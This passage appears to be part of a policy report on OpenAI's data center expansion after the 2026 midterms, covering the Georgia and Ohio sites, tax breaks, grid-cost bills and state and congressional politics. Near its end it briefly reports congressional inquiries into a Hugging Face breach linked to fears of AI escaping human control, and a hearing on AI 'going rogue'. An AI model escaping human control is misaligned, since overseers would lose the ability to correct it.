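The conflict over subsidies is clearer. Hinojosa wants Texas to end them, and Sherrod Brown attacked government support for corporations in his Ohio Senate campaign. OpenAI would keep tax breaks and make their terms public. Its request for more clean electricity incentives should be easier for Democrats to support, since their party created most of the incentives that Republicans later cut.

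The widest disagreement is over moratoriums. The Democrats who flipped the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio promised to pause new data center permits, Seetharaman reported. Lehane had attacked the idea the day before the election in a memo that Politico published. He imagined Democratic presidential candidates raising their hands for a moratorium at an early 2028 event, according to *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026). In his scenario, the United States loses its lead in AI to China six months later for lack of computing power. He wrote that backing a moratorium could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", which later hurt several Democrats who had voted for it.

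Lehane's comparison poorly fits what most of the new governors can do. A long national halt could plausibly slow American AI companies, but a pause of several months in one state would mostly delay projects or move them elsewhere. His argument becomes stronger if many large states stop approvals at once, or if legislatures can't agree on the rules that would end a pause.

Lehane also wrote that OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese influence operations spreading the claim that AI construction raises household bills. Such operations may exist, but the extra costs in PJM's auctions give Americans a better reason to believe the claim.

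A compromise is still possible, because some Democrats, including Hinojosa, would lift a moratorium once new laws passed. Those laws could include rules like the ones in the Blueprint, and OpenAI would then have an interest in helping to pass them quickly. The company would probably have to make concessions on subsidies.

### Did OpenAI write the commitments before the vote?

OpenAI probably did most of the work on these commitments before the election. Seetharaman reported that the policies had been in development since August, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, attributed a similar claim to OpenAI. The company's own publications support this, since it had promised local plans in January and an Ohio Community Compact in August. The two days after the election would also have been very little time to write the November documents from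 scratch.

OpenAI also seems to have planned the release around the vote. On November 1, Axios reported that the company was preparing a large publicity campaign for after the midterms, according to *OpenAI即将启动大规模公关宣传* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The campaign might include a new name for data centers. On November 2, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026) reported the name OpenAI used three days later.

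The commitments may still have been connected to the backlash. Opposition was already widespread by August, so OpenAI had good reason to prepare for a hostile election whichever party won. Sataua reported that after the results came in, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that voters had made their concerns clear and that the company needed to "respond with concrete action". The vote may have affected how OpenAI presented the documents more than what it put in them.

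### The name "compute campus" and other reactions

OpenAI argues that "compute campus" describes an economic role beyond the buildings. According to Sataua, the company says specialized equipment and regular hardware upgrades can create lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers. The change in wording is smaller than the headlines suggested, since OpenAI was already using the terms "Stargate campuses" and "AI campuses" in January.

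Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that you can't "rename your way out of a problem". He argued that a new name works best after the product has improved, and that "campus" suggests a university when the site is closer to a warehouse. By that standard, OpenAI introduced the name too early, because no site had yet operated under the Compact. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought the term might confuse residents at first, but expected them to go back to seeing "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their bills.

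Both men were reacting mainly to the name. No leading Democratic official, union, consumer advocate or local opposition group appears to have responded publicly in detail to the Compact's terms in the first days after its release. Their silence is weak evidence of whether they will accept the Compact, since few communities can use it yet.

OpenAI's leaders have treated the problem partly as one of communication. On November 4, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said OpenAI needed to explain better why data centers can benefit local people, Seetharaman reported. Better explanations won't satisfy residents who understand the benefits but still want the right to refuse a data center.

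Some Democrats may also distrust OpenAI's leaders. Brockman personally gave $25 million to a Trump super PAC in 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee. When reporters asked how OpenAI would deal with Democratic skepticism, Lehane pointed to his long experience in the party, including work for the Clinton administration and Al Gore's presidential campaign.

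## Georgia and Ohio: promises made to two counties

OpenAI has committed money for school meals in Effingham County, Georgia, and childcare in Pike County, Ohio, where it plans to build its two largest sites. Both grants are small compared with the tax breaks on offer. Both states have just elected a Democratic governor who promised to pause new data center permits.

### Effingham County: a site OpenAI develops itself

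OpenAI calls the Georgia site Project Camellia. It covers about 1,400 acres of an industrial park near Rincon, outside Savannah. An elementary school with more than 900 pupils is less than a mile away. Georgia Power will supply 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032 under a 25-year agreement, The Current GA (2026) reported. The plan grew from four buildings in July to six by late October, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026).

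The usual cost figure of $20 billion comes from county leaders, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). That figure probably leaves out most of the chips. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that executives quote, a fully equipped 3.2 GW site would cost about $160 billion. Lee (2026) reported that OpenAI's local affiliate, Octans Georgia, owns the land.

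OpenAI insisted that county officials sign NDAs while it compared locations, so residents first heard of the project when the company announced it on July 22. More than 100 people protested at an open house the next day, Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *OpenAI in Georgia*. Residents also had no earlier say because the project needed no rezoning hearing. The land was already zoned for industry, and by Van Brimmer's account the county had listed data centers as a permitted use there since late 2024.

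On August 26 the Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates Georgia Power, approved the power contract. The same day, a regional planning agency released its final report on the project, the last thing the county needed before it could vote on a preliminary site plan, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved for Effingham center* (2026).

The county scheduled that vote for Election Day. Commissioner Roger Burdette said he needed clearer assurances about noise and safety, and the board postponed the decision, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). The commissioners unanimously approved the plan two weeks later, on November 17.

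OpenAI needs further approvals before it can build. Its representative had told the board that many engineering details would come in a later development plan, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026). The county may therefore accept the layout before it settles the details that determine the noise.

The commissioners also postponed until January a proposed moratorium on future data centers, as Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*. The moratorium would not stop OpenAI's project and could even help the company by keeping out rivals for local power and workers.

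### The agreement to cut power at the peak

Georgia Power can cut the site's supply by up to 1,000 MW when the grid is under strain. That is nearly a third of the full supply and roughly the output of one reactor at Plant Vogtle, the state's largest nuclear station. The completed data center could still draw the other 2,200 MW.

The agreement could free 1,000 MW for other customers at peak demand, which is what utilities build for, while taking little energy from OpenAI. For example, if Georgia Power made the full cut for 100 hours in a year, it would withhold 100,000 megawatt-hours. That is about 1.1% of the 8.76 million megawatt-hours a constant 1,000 MW load uses in a year, and less than 0.4% of what the whole site could use.

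Whether other customers save money depends on how Georgia Power plans for the cut. If it counts on the cut, it can build up to 1,000 MW less generating capacity. If it treats the cut as an emergency backup, it will build the same plants, and the agreement will only make blackouts less likely.

The public terms don't answer that question. They also don't specify how many hours a year Georgia Power can call for the cut, how long each cut can last, how much notice OpenAI gets or what happens if OpenAI doesn't comply. "Up to" 1,000 MW might also mean much less in the early years, when the site is smaller.

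Another gap is that OpenAI could respond to a cut by switching to backup generators and keeping every computer running, instead of pausing work such as model training. Both options would relieve the grid equally, but generators would put exhaust and noise near homes and a school, quite possibly on the hottest afternoons of the year.

Georgia Power expects revenue from large contracts to lower a typical household's bill by $180 a year from 2029, according to WSB-TV's *New data center may use more electricity than anything else in Georgia* (2026). The estimate covers the utility's large customers together, so not all of the saving would come from OpenAI.

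In March, environmental and faith groups asked a court to review the commission's approval of Georgia Power's expansion, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. They argued that the utility hadn't proved it needed all the new capacity, and that other customers could end up paying for plants built for data centers that never sign contracts. OpenAI has since signed a contract, which reduces that risk for its 3.2 GW but not for the rest of the expansion.

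### Taxes and school meals in Effingham County

The Current GA (2026) reported that the head of the county's Industrial Development Authority expects OpenAI to pay about $870 million in taxes over 15 years. OpenAI would get a 50% break on property tax during that time. If the $870 million is all property tax, the break is also worth $870 million, or $58 million a year. That is $145,000 a year for each of the 400 long-term jobs the county initially expects, about four times the figure per job in Saline Township.

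The break isn't final. The Current GA (2026) reported that the authority, which sold the land, would probably need to take back legal title, though not control.

Homeowners may benefit before the data center opens. According to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Land Sale Could Bring $38.6M in Effingham Tax Relief*, officials proposed passing $90 million from the land sale to the county over three years, as part of a plan to provide about $38.6 million in property tax relief in the first year. The authority approved the $90 million deal on August 31. The tax relief gives homeowners a direct reason to support the project, but the money from the sale is a one-time source of funding.

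OpenAI's $4.8 million grant pays for free breakfast and lunch for about 14,000 pupils in the 2026–27 school year. That is roughly $340 per pupil, or a little under $2 per school day. A family with three children would notice the roughly $1,000 a year, but the whole grant is 0.024% of even the $20 billion cost figure for the project, and about 8% of the tax OpenAI might save each year.

The grant covers one year. OpenAI has also promised $80 million in community benefits over the life of the project. Spread over the 25-year power agreement, that is $3.2 million a year, which wouldn't keep the meals free even if the county spent all of it on them.

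### Who supports and opposes the Georgia site

Three residents sued Effingham County on September 2 over an ordinance that allows data centers on industrial land. They say commissioners approved it on August 4 without the public hearings that state law and the county's own rules require, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026). They want a judge to throw out the ordinance but haven't asked the court to stop the project. Greg Gilluly, one of their attorneys, told Lee that they filed the suit "not necessarily to attack AI in general" but to attack the process.

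The effect of a win for the residents depends on when the county first allowed data centers. If it has allowed them since 2024, as Van Brimmer found, OpenAI might still be able to rely on the earlier rule even if the residents win. If the August ordinance first allowed them, the county approved a site plan in November under a rule that a court could void.

Two members of the county's own planning board resigned over the summer after raising concerns about what the board knew, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Planning Board Resignations Raise Data Center Questions* (2026).

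Effingham votes heavily Republican, so much of the anger there comes from people who don't normally vote for Democrats. Some Republican leaders like the deal. Jon Burns, the speaker of the Georgia House, said in August that using such projects to fund tax relief could be a model for the rest of the state.

Senator Raphael Warnock, the most prominent Democratic critic, has proposed a statewide moratorium, though a US senator can't impose one on Georgia. He would exempt a project only if it raised no water or power bills, received no "sweetheart" tax deal, used no NDAs, caused no air or water pollution and left no doubt about noise and light, according to his office. OpenAI's project has already failed the NDA condition and would probably fail the tax condition.

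### Pike County: a site OpenAI will rent

The Ohio project is much larger, at about 8 GW of IT power, and OpenAI has less control over it because the company will be SB Energy's tenant. The planned campus near Piketon would have up to 17 buildings, with construction due to run through 2032. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* cites a New York Times figure that the whole project could cost as much as $500 billion. That is plausible, since 8 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt, plus the planned power plants and lines, comes to about $437 billion.

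Officials broke ground in March at the former uranium plant, which has a long history of radioactive contamination. But the first buildings may go up on private land nearby. Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that SB Energy's permit applications identify just over 1,000 acres there. The company needs the state's permission to fill streams and wetlands on that land.

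County officials describe the campus as "self-powered", but that isn't true of the first 800 MW. After that, SB Energy plans to build more than 9 GW of new gas plants. Even that may not be enough, because computers that draw 8 GW need a site supply of 9.6 to 12 GW, based on Epoch AI's estimate of cooling and other overhead. The campus would probably draw any shortfall from PJM's grid, adding to the pressure on prices there. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised that SB Energy would pay for grid upgrades, but it didn't commit to cut the campus's power use when demand peaks, as it did in Georgia.

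### What Pike County would get

On November 18, the Pike County commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet with SB Energy. The presiding commissioner said it "was finalized at 1:30 in the morning" and that the board was seeing the full document for the first time, as Salley (2026) reported in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*.

Six days later, about 100 people filled a public meeting on the terms, which the county values at $3 billion to $4 billion, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). Less than half of that total has reasonably settled terms. Pike County (2026) published the details:

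| Payment | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| In place of property tax | $1.5 billion | Assumes all 17 buildings; each building gets a 15-year, 100% exemption |
| Upfront capital | $300 million | A new port authority must exempt construction materials from sales tax |
| Sales tax guarantee | $1.5–2.25 billion | Terms depend on SB Energy's talks with the state |
| Project coordination fund | Up to $6 million | Covers public costs that the project causes |
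| Community foundation | Not set | SB Energy hasn't agreed to it |

The $1.5 billion depends heavily on how much gets built. SB Energy would owe $120 million by 2029 even if no buildings were operating, and then about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. If the company stopped after two buildings, which would roughly match the first 800 MW, the county and its schools would get about $282 million in total.

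The payment per building also looks low. At an illustrative property tax rate of 1.5% of market value, the $5.4 million payment equals the tax on a building worth $360 million. Each planned building would hold roughly half a gigawatt of computers and would almost certainly be worth far more. But the exemption doesn't cover the power plants, so local governments could tax those in full.

A definition in the term sheet applies the terms to the project's owners, tenants and successors as well as SB Energy. That definition could help residents more than any single payment. If the final contract keeps the wording, the terms could bind OpenAI at a site that its own November commitments don't cover.

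OpenAI and SB Energy have jointly committed $6 million to childcare, separate from the $6 million coordination fund. The childcare commitment is about 0.001% of the reported project cost and 0.4% of the payments in place of property tax. Each company has also promised $40 million for a community fund.

Residents at the meeting talked about their land, health and homes (Salley, 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*). These objections would apply to any tenant. Pike County, like Effingham, is heavily Republican, and its two Republican state legislators, Senator Shane Wilkin and Representative Bob Peterson, endorsed the project in SB Energy's announcement. The national building trades unions have signed a memorandum with the campus, which could make the project harder for Democrats to oppose.

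### Which county has the better deal?

| | Effingham County | Pike County |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity | 3.2 GW | About 8 GW (IT) |
| Property tax break | 50% for 15 years | 100% for 15 years, with payments instead |
| Expected local revenue | About $870 million over 15 years | $1.5 billion, or $3–4 billion with the unsettled payments |
| Grant | $4.8 million for school meals | $6 million for childcare, shared with SB Energy |
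| Grant as a share of reported project cost | 0.024% | About 0.001% |
| Larger community funds | $80 million | $80 million from the two companies |
| Long-term jobs | 400 at first | 2,500 |
| Status in late November | Site plan and power contract approved | Term sheet approved, no binding agreement |

Effingham County would collect roughly $18 million a year per gigawatt. Pike County would collect about $12 million from the payments in place of property tax, or $25 million to $31 million if it also won the sales tax guarantee. Pike County would therefore collect more than Effingham only with that guarantee, which remains unsettled.

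Pike County's residents have another advantage, which is that they can read the terms and object before their commissioners sign a contract. Effingham's residents learned of their deal after officials had negotiated most of it. The grants don't change this comparison much because, although they reach families sooner than tax revenue does, a slightly better tax rate would be worth far more.

### What the elections changed in Georgia

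Georgia voters, not the new governor, choose the state's utility regulators. The Public Service Commission has five members, who normally serve staggered six-year terms. Democrats won two seats in November 2025 after campaigning on power bills. Two seats were on the ballot this November, one of them already held by a Democrat, so the party needed to win both for a majority. Jon Ossoff's 18-point win in the Senate race makes a Democratic majority likely.

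A Democratic majority on the commission would come too late to vote on OpenAI's power contract, and Georgia Power or OpenAI could sue if it tried to cancel an approved contract. It would have more influence over new power plants and household rates, which the commission also decides, so it would help determine whether customers ever get the $180 saving.

The governor has more influence over the state agency that issues air permits, and OpenAI will need a permit for any large set of backup generators. A pause on new permits could delay the site even though the county has approved its layout. A longer halt written into law would be harder to pass, since Democrats don't appear to have won the Georgia legislature.

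### Could Ohio halt construction?

A complete halt in Pike County looks unlikely, but a delay to the later phases is a real possibility. The reports of a halt seem to rest on the governor-elect's promise to pause new data center permits. Such a pause wouldn't normally affect existing permits, and the governor-elect can't order one before taking office in January.

The new governor will gain control of Ohio's utility commission only slowly. Governors appoint its five members to five-year terms, and one term normally ends each April. Unless members leave early, the new governor won't have appointed a majority until 2029.

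The Ohio Power Siting Board could change much faster. It approves large power plants and transmission lines, and most of its voting members are state department heads appointed by the governor. One of those departments, the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency, handles air permits and the wetland permits that SB Energy applied for.

The first 800 MW is the least exposed part of the project because it relies mostly on the existing grid, though the lack of a wetland permit in January could still delay it. The other 7 GW or so depends on gas plants and power lines that a skeptical administration could slow for years. Building on federal land wouldn't avoid the problem, since private power plants there generally still need state air permits.

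The governor may prefer to bargain. SB Energy wants a sales tax exemption from the state, and the county's guarantee depends on those talks. To get more for ratepayers, the governor could ask for a binding commitment to cut power use at peak demand, like Georgia's, in return for letting the gas plants go ahead. Stopping the project outright would give up many of the 35,000 expected construction jobs, in a part of Ohio that has been short of work since the uranium plant closed.

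## Congress: what Democratic majorities can do

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 to January 2029, which gives them more power to investigate OpenAI than to regulate it. They need no Republican help to hold hearings, demand documents and choose which bills come to a vote. To change the law, they need the votes of several Republican senators and, almost always, the signature of President Trump, who wants more data centers.

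### What changes in January

The majority party chairs every committee, and the chair largely decides which bills and investigations the committee takes up. The job normally goes to the party's top member on the committee, so the likely chairs are easy to predict, but neither chamber will appoint them until the new Congress meets.

| Committee | Likely chair | Relevant powers |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone, New Jersey | Energy and environmental law; investigations of developers and utilities |
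| House Rules | Jim McGovern, Massachusetts | Terms on which bills reach the House floor |
| House Appropriations subcommittee on the Interior | Chellie Pingree, Maine | First draft of the Interior Department's budget |
| Senate Energy and Natural Resources | Martin Heinrich, New Mexico | Energy policy and public land |
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren, Massachusetts | Banks, securities markets and export controls |

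Outside the Capitol on November 17, McGovern and Pingree called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Pallone had endorsed one in June. But a chair can't commit the party to a moratorium, and even McGovern's Rules Committee usually follows the Speaker, who will probably be Hakeem Jeffries. Jeffries said in the summer that a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated" (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026).

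The most useful new power is probably the subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Many House chairs can issue one alone, while Senate committees usually need a vote or the agreement of the top Republican. If a company refuses, Congress can sue or ask the Justice Department to prosecute, though Trump's appointees would decide whether to bring charges. Committees can also publish what they obtain. For example, Pallone's committee could demand the full power contracts for the Saline Township site from DTE or Oracle and release the terms the public has never seen.

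Spending bills give Democrats some leverage over federal agencies. Congress has to fund the government every year, and the majority could add a condition that bars an agency from, for example, spending money to lease public land to data center developers. The condition would still need Republican votes and Trump's signature, but both sides have a reason to bargain because a deadlock could shut down part of the government.

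A dozen Democrats in Congress already want to limit or ban data centers on federal land, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Want to Ban Data Centers On Federal Lands* (2026), which cited ProPublica. ProPublica had reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who leads the White House's AI push, has tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9939 (119th) Legislative Design* describes a House bill from July that would prohibit AI data centers on federal land.

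Pike County is the OpenAI site most exposed to a ban because part of the campus would be on Energy Department land. A condition in Pingree's bill wouldn't stop the project, since a different subcommittee funds that department. SB Energy could also avoid much of a ban's effect by building on the private land nearby.

### What stays the same

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. With 54 seats on November 5 and two races undecided, Democrats would need four to six Republican votes. They could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, or pass some tax changes without 60 votes through a procedure called reconciliation. The president could still veto a bill passed either way. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

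States and local governments will still control where data centers go and what utilities charge their customers. Congress could pass a law to take over more of that authority, but that law would face the same obstacles. Congress can require a state utility commission to consider a federal rule, but the Constitution prevents it from ordering the commission to adopt one. Congress can also regulate data centers directly or give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission a larger role.

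### The national moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW with liquid cooling or very high-power server racks. That would include all nine OpenAI sites.

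The bill is much stricter than the moratorium Gina Hinojosa has promised in Texas. She would halt new approvals. Under Sanders's bill, construction may not "commence or proceed", so work at half-built sites would have to stop too. The Abilene site could keep running, but the bill also bans "upgrading", which it doesn't define, so Oracle might be unable to replace old chips there.

To end the halt, Congress would have to pass one or more further laws that do all of the following:

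- have the federal government review and approve AI products before their release
- prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public
- keep data centers from raising utility bills or harming the environment
- let affected communities approve or reject a project
- end government subsidies for new data centers and require union jobs
- state expressly that the moratorium is over.

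The local conditions resemble Hinojosa's demands, but the first two conditions have little to do with a data center's neighbors. A developer that resolved every local complaint would still have to wait for Congress to settle national AI policy. Under the Senate's 60-vote threshold, 41 senators could prolong the halt for years by blocking the law needed to end it. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which could slow OpenAI's expansion abroad.

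The bill isn't aimed at OpenAI in particular. Its findings quote Sam Altman's 2023 call for coordination among AI developers, but also quote Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Few members of Congress support a data center moratorium. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, whom her office named in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A House majority is 218 votes. A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported little interest. At least two more supporters have since been elected, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. The House and Senate bills both expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

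A data center moratorium has some Republican support. In November, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to act on data centers before it lost its majority, and his proposals included a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, also a Republican, took a weaker position in July, saying he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told the magazine that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one prepared to stop construction nationally.

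Pallone treats the moratorium mainly as a threat. He told Siegel that he would first seek pollution rules, siting standards and protections for ratepayers, and turn to a moratorium if that failed. The threat isn't very strong while Trump can veto a moratorium, though companies planning sites for the 2030s have to consider who might be president after him.

### Making data centers pay their grid costs

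Both parties say that data centers should pay for the grid upgrades they need, but they disagree about whether to require it. The U.S. House's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) would set a federal standard for recovering the "full, incremental costs" of upgrades that serve very large customers, but state regulators would only have to consider adopting it.

The bill passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee 52–0 (*Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, 2026) and then the full House 417–3. Kathy Castor, the Florida Democrat who sponsored it with a Colorado Republican, argued that data centers should pay instead of families, farmers and small businesses. Castor (2026) said in committee that electric bills had risen more than 18% on average in a year and a half, and warned that data centers could push them higher.

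Senate Democrats blocked the bill twice in September. Heinrich objected on September 17, when Senator Jon Husted tried to pass it without a recorded vote. Goddard (2026), in *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill*, quoted Punchbowl News on the Democrats' awkward choice between opposing a bill that nearly every House Democrat had supported and giving Husted a victory on the main issue of his race against Sherrod Brown. On September 30 the bill won 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted for it, including both Georgia senators.

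Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless", and he had a point. States would have one year to start considering the standard and two years to finish, so if Trump signed the same bill in March 2027, they could wait until March 2029 and then reject it. The standard also covers upgrades but not market prices, so it would do nothing about the extra costs in PJM's capacity auctions.

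*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes two stronger bills that Democrats have backed. One of them, the GRID Savings Act, would make data centers that need at least 150 MW cover their grid costs. This would turn OpenAI's promise to cover those costs into a legal duty and extend it to sites that its partners run.

The GRID Act, which Hawley introduced with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would bar new data centers of 20 MW or more from connecting to the grid. That would keep them out of PJM's auctions and prevent them from helping to pay the grid's fixed costs. Developers would probably burn more gas on site, as they plan to do in Shackelford County. A project like the one in Effingham County couldn't go ahead in its current form.

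Congress could also raise costs through the tax code. Lauren Bridges, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, told Edwards that Democrats might tax data centers directly or reduce their tax incentives. Oracle and SoftBank would probably pay first, as with a repeal of the Texas sales tax exemption.

### Disclosure and conditional support

Disclosure may be the easiest area for compromise, because Hawley, Sanders and OpenAI all support some version of it. The GRID Act would make data centers publish their current and expected utility use. Sanders's bill would require the Energy Department to report quarterly on each site's energy, water, noise, emissions, jobs and agreements with utilities and governments. The department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check the figures. A standalone disclosure law with these requirements would give residents near partner-run sites much of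 the information that OpenAI's Compact promises at other sites.

Many Democrats want construction to continue on better terms. Schumer told union leaders in July that data centers must "pay their fair share" but that his caucus had not said, "Don't build data centers," Siegel reported. Castor also rejected stopping everything. Tim Profeta of Duke University told Edwards he expected new Democratic leaders to look for ways to allow responsible development, like the governors of Virginia and New Jersey. He also said AI investment could help pay for clean energy and a stronger grid.

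This position is closest to OpenAI's own, since the company also wants more clean electricity and more training for union workers. It would be hard to enact under Trump, because Republicans cut the clean energy incentives in 2025.

### Congressional questions to OpenAI and its partners

The best-known congressional inquiries to OpenAI in 2026 concerned the behavior of its AI systems, not its data centers. In September, senators of both parties separately asked the company for information about a breach of Hugging Face, an AI startup. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) connected the requests to fears that AI programs could escape human control. Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI after the July incident and asked experts at a hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue". A Democrat will replace him as subcommittee chair in January and decide whether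 to continue that work.

Over four months, Pallone's staff met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI, among others, to discuss their data centers' energy use and environmental effects and their commitments to communities. OpenAI isn't on Siegel's list, but Oracle owns the chips at five of OpenAI's nine sites and could answer many of the same questions.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has looked into SoftBank, and in August she publicized its confirmation that it had given $50 million to Trump's presidential library. The donation came two months before Trump announced a lease for one of SoftBank's data centers, according to her office's *SoftBank Confirms $50 Million Donation to Trump Library* (2026). The lease is probably the one in Pike County, where SB Energy will be OpenAI's landlord. The timing gives Democrats a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that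 the donation influenced the lease.

Warren will probably chair the Banking Committee, as reported. She has been its top Democrat since January 2025.

The committee could examine how OpenAI pays for its expansion, though it has no power over electricity rates. It could ask for lease commitments, revenue forecasts and loan terms, and find out which banks, insurers and pension funds would lose money if OpenAI abandoned a site. Nvidia's guarantee in Pike County is an obvious place to start. Warren could also ask whether OpenAI wants federal help. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government backstop for data center financing in November 2025, then said the company wasn't seeking one. Because OpenAI is privately held, a subpoena could reveal financial details that investors in a public company would already know.

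### Trump's position

Trump wants data centers built quickly, with companies paying for their own power. In its voluntary *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), his White House asks large AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy they need. By late July, 23 Republican governors and no Democratic governors had signed it, according to SAN's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. Trump said he would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act.

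Trump promoted the data center industry throughout the campaign. In August he said that a mayor or governor should "absolutely want" a data center for the jobs and taxes (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic*, 2026). In an interview, he called Texas's pause "a mistake", saying that other communities want the money (Texas Tribune, 2026). In an overnight post on October 21, he urged companies and local governments to "make deals" (Raw Story, *Trump creates new problems for Republicans with overnight post on hot-button issue*, 2026).

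After the election, Trump said he would work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index. McDowell News' *Data center politics* reported his earlier prediction that the income would go to "red States, and some blue". Trump is therefore encouraging states to compete for data centers, not forcing them to accept any. OpenAI can move a future project to a friendlier state, but not the buildings and power lines already under construction.

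Overriding state AI laws is a separate matter from overriding local zoning. The Texas Tribune reported in May that Senator Ted Cruz was trying to block states from regulating AI. Trump's executive order of December 2025 had the same general aim, but its plan for federal legislation exempted state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A bill forcing data centers on unwilling communities would be unlikely to pass a Democratic Congress.

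### What could become law before 2029

| Proposal | Main supporters | Effect on OpenAI's sites | Could it become law before 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National moratorium | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, McGovern | Stops construction and perhaps chip upgrades | Almost certainly not |
| No grid connections at 20 MW or more (GRID Act) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Pushes new sites toward their own power plants | Unlikely |
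| Compulsory payment of grid costs at 150 MW or more (GRID Savings Act) | Senate Democrats | Makes the promise to pay binding, including at partner-run sites | Possible in a weaker form |
| A cost standard that states must consider (Ratepayer Protection Act) | Castor, Husted, Trump | None until a state adopts it | More likely than the others |
| Public reports on energy and water | Hawley, Blumenthal, Sanders | Reveals more about partner-run sites | Possible |
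| A ban on federal land | About a dozen Democrats | Affects part of Pike County | Unlikely, except as a condition in a spending bill |

Grid costs offer the best chance of passing a stronger law. Trump has said it's "only fair" for companies to pay, and Republican senators saw Husted lose after Democrats called his bill too weak. A compromise might make payment compulsory only for the largest new sites, or combine the Ratepayer Protection Act with disclosure rules. But Democrats may prefer campaigning on the issue again in 2028 to sharing credit for a modest law, and Republicans may not want to vote for a federal mandate on electricity.

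The main effect of the proposed moratorium will be publicity. A floor vote would put every member's position on record before the 2028 elections, so supporters want one and Democratic leaders may try to avoid it. Castor and other members who favor construction would have to vote against colleagues whose voters want it to stop.

Hearings could have more practical effect, because they can give states evidence to act on. If a committee published the Saline Township contracts and they left ratepayers exposed, Michigan's regulators would face pressure to demand better terms. OpenAI would have stronger evidence for its case if the protections were as strong as DTE claims.

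## OpenAI's decision to keep expanding

Three days after the election, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company would keep investing in data centers. She gave no opening date for any site. Two days earlier, OpenAI's leaders had reportedly discussed whether to revise their capacity expectations for 2027. OpenAI has enough cash to continue for now, but its revenue barely grew in October and November. Slow revenue growth is probably a bigger threat to its plans over the next year than the new governors are.

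### What Friar and Altman said

Friar gave the interview on November 6 at a Citi conference in Pebble Beach, California, according to 钛媒体's *选举结果不改OpenAI扩张计划*. Asked about the midterms, she said she had to keep thinking about how to "keep investing to meet customer demand", Reuters reported. She added that this would mean raising more capital, and that OpenAI had built relationships early with the largest cloud companies. OpenAI would also keep building relationships with communities, she said, "so we can get the compute we need".

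Landymore took this as a sign that OpenAI would ignore the voters. Friar did say the company would work to build trust if the election brought more attention to data centers and communities. But she described local trust mainly as a way to get computing power, and she didn't say what OpenAI would do if a community still refused.

She also said she didn't think anything had significantly affected the company and that it still aimed to go public in 2027, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CFO弗莱尔：今年美国中期选举不会影响公司的IPO计划* (2026). Because a finance chief who is raising money has good reason to sound confident, her remarks are better evidence of what OpenAI wants to do than of how fast it can build.

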